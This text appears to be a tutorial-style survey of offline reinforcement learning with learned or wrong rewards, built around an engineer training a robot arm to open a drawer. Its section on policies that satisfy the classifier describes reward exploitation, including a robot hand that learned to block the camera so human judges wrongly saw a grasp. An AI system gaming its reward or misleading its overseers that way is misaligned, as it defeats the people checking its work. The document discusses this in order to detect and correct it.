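Reweighting raised the score in the last row of the table from 9.9 to 33.2. On ten simulated tasks in which a robot picked up and placed objects using camera images, the average success rate was 60.8% with the labelled data alone, 67.3% with UDS and 75.0% with reweighted UDS. But the weights depend on Q-values that the algorithm learns from the same zero labels. If no labelled attempt showed the firm grip, reweighting could discard the unlabelled attempts that did.

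### Comparison with learned rewards

Yu and colleagues also compared UDS with three ways of learning a reward. One was an ordinary model trained on the labelled data to predict rewards. The other two, VICE and RCE, used the labelled successes as positive examples and all the unlabelled data as negatives. CQL trained the policy in every case.

In two simulated mazes, the learners had 10,000 expert transitions with rewards and a large unlabelled log. UDS scored 82.7 in the medium maze and 33.1 in the large one, compared with 17.2 and 0.7 for training on the labelled data alone. Policies trained with any of the three learned rewards scored zero in both mazes.

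The next comparison used four Meta-World tasks, each of which borrowed unlabelled data from the other three. The table gives success rates for the ordinary reward model and UDS. Its second column shows how often the borrowed data already met the task's success condition, which makes the zero labels wrong:

| Task | Borrowed data already successful | Labelled data only | Reward model | UDS | Reweighted UDS |
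|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | 47.4% | 14.5% | 0.0% | 51.9% | 61.3% |
| Close door | 99.2% | 4.0% | 99.3% | 12.3% | 54.0% |
| Open drawer | 0.1% | 16.0% | 13.3% | 61.8% | 73.5% |
| Close drawer | 91.6% | 99.0% | 50.3% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On average, UDS reached 56.4%, the reward model 41.0%, VICE 21.5% and RCE 0.7%. Yu and colleagues emphasise that UDS did well although about 60% of the borrowed data were successes. That 60% average is misleading because it comes mostly from the two closing tasks, where the door or drawer was already closed at the start of the borrowed attempts. The zero labels were almost always right for opening the drawer. They were almost always wrong for closing the door, and the reward model did far better than UDS on that task. The door-opening result is the best evidence that UDS can tolerate many wrong labels.

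Useful behaviour in the data mattered more than correct labels in a further test, which varied the share of successes in the borrowed data. UDS had an average success rate of 57.4% when 90% of the borrowed data were successful and 21.4% when 5% were, although the labels were much more accurate in the second case.

Yu and colleagues give a plausible reason why zero labels can beat a learned reward. A reward model overrates some states and underrates others, and the policy then learns to favor the overrated ones. Zero labels avoid this problem because they are never too high.

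The comparison does not show that learned rewards are generally worse, partly because the reward models had little data. Doubling the expert labels to 20,000 on the hopping task raised the ordinary model's score from 51.7 to 96.7, close to UDS's 99.2. The distance-based methods SEABO and ReLOAD also did well on maze tasks like those where the reward models scored zero. In the ORIL experiments, flat labels, which use nearly the same idea as UDS, did worse than a trained classifier.

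### Why staying within the data can be enough

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) explains more generally why training with wrong rewards can give good results. A pessimistic algorithm favors actions that keep the robot in familiar states for a long time, a tendency the paper calls the survival instinct. If every policy that stays in familiar states is also good at the task, the reward hardly matters.

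Their first example is a grid world where reaching a key earns $+1$ and touching lava earns $-1$. Each recording ends at a time limit, or earlier if the agent touches lava. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. Li and colleagues trained a pessimistic algorithm, PEVI, with three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. All three led to the same policy, which reached the key, while behaviour cloning failed.

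A simplified version shows why. Suppose the algorithm plans 100 steps ahead and gives each step missing from a recording the lowest possible value, $-1$. The agent earns the reward for the key or the lava only once:

| Recorded attempt | Steps covered | Value with zero rewards | Value with random rewards | Value with reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches lava | 10 | −90 | −85 | −89 |
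| Wanders until the time limit | 50 | −50 | −25 | −50 |
| Reaches the key and stays | 100 | 0 | 50 | −1 |

Reaching the key is best in every column, even when the reward for doing so is negative, because the missing steps outweigh the rewards. PEVI also subtracts a penalty that is smaller for actions recorded more often, so it avoids rare actions.

Behaviour cloning copies actions that are common in the recordings, regardless of where they lead. If many recordings contain a step towards the lava, it may copy that step, even though those recordings end soon afterwards.

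### Positive data bias

Li and colleagues show that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the reward it was given, $\tilde r$, with a policy that never reaches a state-action pair outside the log. The proof uses the fact that pessimism guards against any reward that agrees with $\tilde r$ on the log but is much lower elsewhere. One such reward subtracts a large penalty for every step outside the log, so a policy that does well under it must rarely take such a step.

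They then define how much the data alone can guide a policy. Let $r$ be the true reward, $\pi^*$ its best policy and $V_r^\pi$ the true return of a policy $\pi$. A log is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a class of rewards if, whichever of them the algorithm receives as $\tilde r$, every policy $\pi$ that solves the constrained problem to within a small error $\delta$ satisfies

$$V_r^{\pi} \ge V_r^{\pi^*} - \epsilon - O(\delta).$$

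The definition therefore covers the worst policy that could result from the most misleading reward in the class. If even that policy loses little true return, $\epsilon$ is small and the positive bias is strong.

For example, if the drawer log contained only a perfect controller's attempts, the only way to stay within the log would be to open the drawer as that controller does, so the bias would be infinite. A log from poor controllers can also have a strong positive bias if someone stops every attempt that starts to go wrong, because long recordings then contain mostly good behaviour.

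Expert data are not necessarily positively biased. If an excellent operator occasionally lets go of the handle, the log contains that mistake, and a policy could repeat it while staying within the behavior the data cover. Cloning would still do well because it copies how often the operator takes each action.

The main theorem assumes that the log covers everything the best policy does. If the algorithm is pessimistic enough, then for every reward in the class the learned policy comes within about $\epsilon$ of the best true return and rarely leaves the logged states. The remaining error shrinks with more data and more pessimism. Either a correct reward or a strong positive bias is therefore enough. The analysis does not cover how hard it may be to find such a policy with a neural network.

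### Sixteen thousand trained agents

Li and colleagues tested the three wrong rewards on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks. They used five algorithms: IQL, CQL, the provably pessimistic ATAC and PSPI, and a decision transformer, a network that predicts actions from recent history and a target return. They trained about 16,000 agents, including the runs for choosing settings.

These are the scores for ATAC on seven of the D4RL datasets, averaged over ten runs:

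| Log | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random actions | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, half-trained controller | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Hopper, many policies | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, many policies | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
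| HalfCheetah, half-trained controller | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Agents trained with wrong rewards still performed well in the first three rows. The hopper and walker recordings stop when the robot falls, so longer attempts usually have higher returns. The expert log contains little bad behaviour to learn from. On the half-trained hopper log, all three wrong rewards gave better results than the true one.

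The logs from many policies contain several ways of staying upright, some much better than others, and choosing between them required a good reward. Even on these logs, training with wrong rewards worked much better than cloning. Every HalfCheetah attempt lasts 1,000 steps, so length is no guide to quality. On the mixed HalfCheetah log, ATAC scored about half as much with wrong rewards as with the true reward.

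The results for IQL and CQL are harder to interpret, because much of the apparent effect of a wrong reward may come from missing data. Before training with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the robot fell, so that falling would not count as staying within the data. On the hopper log from many policies, IQL scored 61.0 with the true reward and between 1.5 and 16.5 with the wrong ones, but it scored only 6.1 with the true reward when the same transitions were removed. Removing them also lowered CQL's score from 79.7 to 4.4, whereas ATAC's barely changed.

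For each Meta-World task, a script produced 10 clean attempts and 100 noisy ones, and the policies then had to reach new goals. ATAC inserted a peg in 82% of trials with the true reward and 83% to 92% with wrong rewards, while behavior cloning succeeded in 58%. Success at opening a drawer depended more on the reward. IQL succeeded in 93% of trials with the true reward, 84% with a zero reward and 52% with the reversed reward, while cloning succeeded in 88%.

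These tasks had a positive bias partly because Li and colleagues changed them so that an attempt ended at success, with a marker that made the final state permanent. In the original version, every attempt lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues expect no general advantage for successful recordings.

They also chose the settings separately for each dataset and each reward, by running the policies in the simulator and measuring their true score. The policies trained with the wrong rewards therefore benefited somewhat from the true reward. The experiments used no camera images, so the results may not apply to the drawer log.

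### Wrong rewards as a control

Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine check, and they turn the results into an estimate of positive bias:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negative}}),\,0\}}.$$

Here $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three terms are the true returns of the policies trained with wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and these policies earn 90, 85 and 60, the formula gives $100/(100-60) = 2.5$. The result would be 1 if the worst policy earned nothing and infinite if it matched the best return.

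The engineer could apply the check as follows:

1. Train one policy with the learned reward and another by plain cloning.
2. Train three more on the same log with the same algorithm, using zero rewards, random rewards and the learned reward with its sign reversed.
3. Treat the ends of attempts identically in every run, and spend the same effort on choosing settings.
4. Score every policy by whether it opens the drawer, not by the learned reward.
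5. Compare the learned-reward policy with each control, then compute the estimate.

Suppose the controls score 90 out of 100 with zero rewards, 85 with random rewards and 60 with the reversed reward. If a policy trained with the learned reward scores 92, that reward has added almost nothing. This doesn't prove the reward wrong, since even a perfect one could add at most 10 points. If the policy scored 75, the learned reward would be making it worse than training with zero rewards. The reversed-reward control shows that a bad reward could lower the score by at least 30 points.

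The estimate alone cannot distinguish a useful reward from a poor log. On D4RL's scale, where 100 is expert level, the half-trained HalfCheetah log has an estimate of $100/(100-41.4) = 1.7$. The true reward raised ATAC's score only from about 43 to 51, even though such a low estimate suggests that the reward should matter a great deal. The estimate is low mostly because the log is far from expert behaviour.

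The effect of the zero-reward control also depends on the algorithm. With zero rewards, IQL's values should all be zero and its weights all equal, so it reduces to cloning. Consistent with this, it scored 53.1 on the half-trained hopper log, compared with 53.3 for cloning. TD3+BC divides its Q-values by their average size, so with zero rewards it would magnify small errors in the network, and a constant reward is therefore not neutral for it.

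These controls help to interpret the earlier results for distance-based rewards. On the same nine D4RL locomotion datasets, the IQL scores reported by Li and colleagues total 663 with true rewards and 439 with zero rewards. SEABO, OTR and ReLOAD scored between 686 and 733 with IQL, so their rewards probably added useful information. ORIL's classifier has two published totals, and the lower one, 434, is no better than the total with zero rewards. ATAC reached 630 with zero rewards, so a similar total from ATAC with a learned reward would have been much weaker evidence that the reward helped.

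Some researchers now include such a control. The SMODICE experiments included a zero-reward version in 2022, though only with demonstrations. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which learns rewards from people's choices between alternatives, trains IQL with true rewards and with zero rewards on every task. For most tasks, scores with the learned rewards fall between these two scores. The paper uses the two scores to check that the choice of reward affects results on a dataset.

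### Choosing what goes into the log

Broad data increase both the benefit of a good reward and the harm from a bad one. In the ATAC table's hopper results, for example, switching from the half-trained controller's log to the log from many policies raised the score with the true reward from 84.8 to 101.5, but lowered the worst score with a wrong reward from 91.5 to 48.1.

If the engineer has tested her classifier on near misses and trusts it, she should use the whole log, including the attempts by scripts and half-trained policies. If she does not trust it, she could start with the operators' attempts, provided most of them succeeded. The resulting policy might be slower or less adaptable than the best possible one, but the data would contain fewer bad actions that the classifier could wrongly score highly.

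She can also remove behaviour she never wants. If she deletes every attempt that opened the wrong drawer, a pessimistic algorithm should tend to avoid that drawer even if the classifier scores it highly. Li and colleagues tested a similar idea on 16 simulated safety tasks by deleting every transition that broke a safety rule and then running ATAC unchanged. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on 9 tasks, while the best specialised algorithm for each task, using all the data, did so on 7. But on the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of about three to six.

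The way recordings end can also create a bias in the wrong direction. If the operators stopped recording as soon as the drawer opened, the successful attempts are the shortest ones. Unless the data mark an open drawer as a permanent final state, a pessimistic algorithm may avoid opening it because the data don't show what happens afterwards. Li and colleagues warn that with such a negative bias, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. The engineer should therefore check how successful and failed attempts end before she spends more time on the classifier.

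## Checking the learned reward and the policy before use

The engineer can do most of the checking on stored images before she lets a new policy move the arm. She checks the learned reward first, because its errors will carry over into any estimate of the policy's performance that uses it.

### Counting false and missed successes

The engineer labels some logged images by hand and keeps them out of the classifier's training. She then checks the classifier's recall, which is the share of real successes it finds, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of failures it marks as successes.

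Both rates can look good while the reward is poor. Suppose 5% of logged states are successes, and the classifier has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. For 10,000 states, the counts are:

| | Marked as success | Marked as failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Real failure | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |

The classifier is right 95% of the time, yet half of the states it rewards are failures. A classifier that marked everything as a failure would be just as accurate. The more useful number is precision, the share of marked states that are real successes. If $p$ is the share of successes in the log, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

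$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only from 50% to 51%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would lift it to 83%. A stricter threshold can therefore be worthwhile even if it misses many successes. Even if recall fell to 50%, a false-positive rate of 1% would give a precision of 72%. *VLAW* (2026) used a stricter threshold with a vision-language model that labeled too many failures as successes when it answered yes or no. Accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false successes.

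Published scores seldom show whether a detector will work well enough on a particular log. Many papers give the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random success scores above a random failure. This measure does not depend on how common successes are. *TOPReward* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.965 on 150 successes and 129 failures, but a detector with that score could still have low precision on a log with 5% successes.

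The engineer can measure precision with an error of about five percentage points by labeling 100 marked images, each from a different attempt. Recall is harder to measure because only about one in 360 of the unmarked images in the example is a success. She would do better to find some successful attempts by eye and check whether the classifier marks their final images.

### Why false successes do more harm

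Rewarding failures can do more harm than missing successes, because it trains the policy to go to the wrong place, whereas a policy that misses some successes can still learn from the others. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* by randomly flipping some of the rewards given to a simulated arm as it learned, by practising, to reach a point. The arm learned even when a very large share of successes went unrewarded, but its performance dropped sharply as more failures were rewarded. Failures usually outnumber successes, so flipping the same share of each produces more wrong rewards among the failures, which may explain part of the difference.

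*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found the same asymmetry in simulated games that rewarded agents for following written instructions. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for easy actions, such as moving in a particular direction, and neglected harder ones. The paper's theory is weaker evidence than its experiments because it shows only that false successes raise an upper bound on the loss.

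*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a sharper limit for a language model system that generates many answers and picks one that a yes-or-no reward accepts. If a generated answer is correct with probability $p$ and the reward has perfect recall and a false-positive rate of $F$, the chance of picking a correct answer cannot exceed $p/(p+(1-p)F)$, however many answers the system generates. If the reward misses some successes, the system only needs to generate more answers. The same limit would apply if the engineer cloned only the attempts that her classifier accepted. With 5% successes and a 5% false-positive rate, about half of the attempts she cloned would be failures.

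Missed successes still matter if they follow a pattern. For example, the classifier might miss every drawer that the arm opened with a fingertip.

### Ranking whole attempts

The policy learns to maximize an attempt's total reward, so the engineer should also check whether better attempts get higher totals. Kendall's $\tau$ measures this as the number of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose one attempt misses the handle, a second touches it, a third half-opens the drawer and a fourth opens it fully. If the reward swaps the middle two, five pairs are right and one is wrong, so $\tau = (5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

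A learned reward can rise steadily during successful attempts and still rank failed, partial and successful attempts poorly. In *Robometer*, the scores from a version trained only to predict progress had a correlation of 0.93 with elapsed time in successful videos, but their $\tau$ across failed, partial and successful attempts was 0.31. Training on comparisons between attempts, including failed ones, raised $\tau$ to 0.64 and left the correlation almost unchanged.

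An overall ranking can also hide one kind of failure. Luo and colleagues split the AUROC into two parts,

$$A = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. If these make up 7% of failures and the reward cannot tell them from successes, an AUROC of 0.98 on the other failures still gives 0.95 overall. The engineer should therefore calculate the score separately for each kind of failure.

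Luo and colleagues also derived a way to predict which failures will increase. When training shifts a policy slightly towards higher rewards, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds that of the attempts it can replace. Suppose 25% of attempts succeed and score 0.9, 5% open the wrong drawer and score 0.8, and 70% achieve little and score 0.2. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both score above the overall average of 0.41, so both should increase. If training weights each attempt by $\exp(\text{score}/0.2)$, successes rise to 83% and wrong-drawer failures double to 10%.

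They tested the rule by predicting, before training, which of three cube arrangements would lead a simulated robot to stack the wrong cube more often. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they disappeared. The check held in all nine studies they applied it to. All of these robots learned by practising, but the check needs only recorded attempts from the initial policy.

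### Does a more accurate reward give a better policy?

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, studied this question offline. As in the ORIL experiments, they trained policies with CRR on logs from four simulated arm tasks. They compared two kinds of supervision:

- **Whole demonstrations**, 181 to 371 per task. Their method labels the frames after a chosen time as successes and everything else as failures. It then trains two classifiers on separate halves of the data, and each repeatedly relabels the other's half.
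- **Frame-by-frame labels** on only 16 to 47 demonstrations. The classifier learns from these and treats every frame in the unlabelled episodes as a failure.

Both came close to the results with true rewards on several tasks, while cloning the demonstrations reached only one third to two thirds of that level. Frame-by-frame labels are therefore most useful when demonstrations are scarce. But Konyushkova and colleagues labelled another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose between reward models, more than they used for frame-by-frame training.

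Choosing a reward model by accuracy and recall failed because successes were rare. The classifier's loss on held-out data was also misleading because it treated hidden successes as failures. Precision and two measures that combine precision with recall were more useful. Models that scored very high on these measures reliably produced good policies, but some with low scores did too, and it was hard to tell in advance which model would produce the best policy.

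Later results differ on how closely reward accuracy is related to policy performance. In *RoboReward*, the correlation was 0.83 for policies that practised in simulation. The comparison included a model with no task training and versions from several stages of training, so the quality of the rewards varied widely. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared 15 combinations of reward model and task on a physical robot. Policy success had a correlation of 0.40 with how well the reward model ranked attempts and 0.24 with how well it detected success, and either correlation could be due to chance. The offline experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* also suggest a weak relationship, since markedly better reward models led to similar policies across 12 D4RL tasks.

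These checks are better at rejecting a bad reward than at choosing between good ones. In experiments by Thiruvenkadam and colleagues, the one clearly bad reward gave a cup-stacking scene about half the maximum score before any cup had moved. Both checks identified it as bad, and training with it cut the success rate from 45% to 5%.

The engineer should repeat the checks whenever she adds labels. When Thiruvenkadam and colleagues adapted their reward model with ten labelled robot attempts per task, it improved, but with twenty it became worse than the original. They also trained it for longer with twenty, so the extra data may not be the cause.

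### Choosing which states to label next

Labels chosen at random mostly go to states that a good policy would never visit. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, developed a method called SURE that looks for more useful ones. It first fits a reward $\hat r$ to the existing labels and subtracts a margin for uncertainty:

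$$\tilde r(s,a) = \max\{0,\; \hat r(s,a) - \alpha\,\sigma(s,a)\}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how little information the labels give about a state and action, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the margin. In the simplest case, where labels for one state give no information about others, $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{1+n}$ for a state with $n$ labels. With $\alpha = 1$, a state that people have labelled as a success three times gets a reward of 0.25, and one with fifteen such labels gets 0.69. An unlabelled state gets 0, so the policy gains no reward by reaching it.

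Under simplifying assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that with high probability the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

$$\Gamma + \frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\bigl[\sigma(s,a)^2\bigr]}.$$

The term $\Gamma$ depends only on the log, so labels cannot reduce it. The other term averages the uncertainty over the places that the best policy, $\pi^*$, would visit, so those are the places to label.

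Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so SURE uses the current one. After each label, it retrains the reward and the policy, and picks out the logged transitions with the highest values. It then estimates how strongly each unlabelled transition leads towards them. Mixing this estimate with the frequencies in the log gives a weight $\rho$, and SURE asks for the label with the highest

$$\rho(s,a)\,\frac{\sigma(s,a)^2}{1+\sigma(s,a)^2}.$$

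For example, an unlabelled grip on the handle with $\rho = 0.08$ scores 0.04. A reach with $\rho = 0.10$ that already has three labels scores 0.02, and an unlabelled movement in a far corner with $\rho = 0.01$ scores 0.005. SURE would select the grip for labelling because it has the highest score.

The table shows the share of states that needed labels before IQL reached 95% of its performance with all rewards:

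| Log | SURE | Random choice | Uncertainty alone | Closeness to high values alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 2.25% | 1.96% | 1.46% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.88% | 2.79% | 2.51% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71% | 7.06% | 2.49% | 4.10% |

SURE also needed far fewer labels than choosing examples at random when used with CQL and TD3+BC. But because the logs are large, 0.71% of the HalfCheetah log is still about 1,400 labels. These labels were exact rewards from the simulator, whereas people make mistakes when labeling. Retraining after every label would also be slow with camera images, so the engineer would need to label in batches.

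### When the policy satisfies the classifier and not the user

Training moves a policy towards high scores, so a mistake in the reward that affects few logged states can come to dominate the robot's behaviour. A policy can also learn to exploit a human judge's mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a case in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if the robot was holding the object when it wasn't. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

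Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, had a person correct the classifier while the robot practised. At fixed intervals, their method showed the person the recent image that the classifier rated most likely to show success and asked whether the task was done. Asking about the images on which the classifier was least certain worked less well. A policy exploits false successes, which are found among the images with high scores.

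A physical arm learned three tasks from 80 success examples each, with 25 to 75 questions per task. The table gives success rates over ten trials. VICE is the method described earlier that keeps adding the robot's own states to the negatives:

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Classifier with questions | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
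| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The person answered questions about less than 0.5% of the robot's steps. The engineer can similarly check the highest-scoring images from different attempts in her log, correct the false successes and retrain the classifier. She should add each corrected image to a set of labelled failures, because leaving it in the log, where it already was when the classifier gave it a high score, would change nothing.

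There is less evidence of reward exploitation in purely offline training. Konyushkova and colleagues trained CRR and the unconstrained D4PG on the same logs. With true rewards, D4PG did reasonably well on two tasks and made some progress on the other two. With a learned reward, it failed completely, while CRR stayed close to its results with true rewards. CRR's constraint therefore seems to protect against many reward errors, but not against those involving behavior that the logs cover well, such as rewarding the wrong drawer.

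In the *Robometer* experiments, IQL trained a physical arm on a mixture of expert and poor demonstrations. Policies trained with *Robometer* rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. RoboReward often gave poor attempts high scores, and policies trained with its rewards did no better than those trained with a simple reward for success. These figures come from the best checkpoint for each reward, and a user who cannot test many policies has no direct way to identify that checkpoint.

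### Estimating the policy's value from the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do without running it. A common method, fitted Q evaluation, keeps the policy fixed and repeats the temporal-difference update with the actions that the policy would choose. The average value at the starting states is the estimate $\hat J$. Its error has two parts:

$$J_{\text{true}} - \hat J = (J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{learned}}) + (J_{\text{learned}} - \hat J).$$

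Better evaluation methods can reduce only the second part. If the classifier rewards opening the wrong drawer, a policy that always opens it will get an excellent return even from a perfect evaluator. The engineer can reduce the first part by evaluating with a separate reward, trained on hand labels that were not used to train the policy's reward.

The second part can also be large. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier results show substantial overestimates in several domains, and that the methods offer no principled way to tell when to trust them. The methods' own settings also needed tuning with online tests.

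### Choosing settings without a simulator

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trains policies to hold buses at stops. Following a common procedure, it trains them with different settings and ranks them by the average value each policy's own Q-function gives at the end of training. This takes little compute, but it favours policies with overestimated values. It also cannot compare policies trained on different rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the values by ten. The bus researchers could test every policy in 100 simulated episodes, but the engineer cannot.

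Published results often depend on such tests. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who examined how results change with the number of online evaluations used for tuning and concluded that behaviour cloning outperformed the other methods. The engineer should therefore include a cloned policy among her candidates. She can use her hand labels to choose the reward, start from published settings, and discard any policy whose estimated values exceed the highest possible return, which is 100 if the reward is at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$.

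She can then compare two or three remaining policies on the robot. *A Clean Slate* describes a bandit algorithm for this that gives the next trial to a policy that could still plausibly be the best, so weak candidates use up few trials.

### Short supervised trials

A few trials can reveal a serious fault but cannot establish reliability. If a policy succeeds in ten out of ten trials, its true success rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. After twenty successes out of twenty, the lower bound is 86%. Small trials are also poor at comparing policies, since a difference between 16 and 12 successes out of 20 each could easily be due to chance.

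Thiruvenkadam and colleagues made their comparisons fairer by matching starting positions, randomizing the order, and hiding which policy was running. The engineer can do the same, with someone ready to stop the arm. She should inspect the drawer itself, because judging success through the robot's camera could repeat the classifier's mistakes.

She should also run the classifier on images from the failed trials. High scores mean that the policy did what the reward asked and the reward is wrong. Low scores point to the policy, its value estimates or the log's coverage. The table lists these and other symptoms, with a test for each likely cause:

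| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs score near 1 and all logged images near 0 | The classifier has memorised the photographs | Score held-out photographs and logged images of an open drawer |
| Accuracy is high, but many rewarded states are failures | Successes are rare in the log | Label a sample of the rewarded states and calculate precision |
| Closed drawers score highly when the lamp is on | All the examples share an irrelevant feature | Photograph the same scene with the lamp on and off |
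| Successes and wrong-drawer failures increase together | The classifier's training lacked hard negatives | Calculate the AUROC separately for each kind of failure |
| The robot waits beside the drawer or triggers a safety stop | The reward treats the end of an attempt wrongly | Compare the returns of a success, a long failure and an early stop |
| Values exceed the highest possible return | The Q-function overestimates unlogged actions | Strengthen the policy constraint and retrain |
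| The estimated return is high, but trials fail with high scores | The reward is wrong, and the evaluation repeats its error | Evaluate again with a reward trained on separate labels |
| Trials fail with low scores | The values are wrong or the log lacks coverage | Look for logged attempts that continue successfully from the point of failure |
| The learned reward does no better than a zero reward | The log determines the behaviour, or the reward carries no information | Run the wrong-reward controls and compare them with cloning |
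| Results change greatly between training runs | Training is unstable | Repeat with several random seeds and stopping points |
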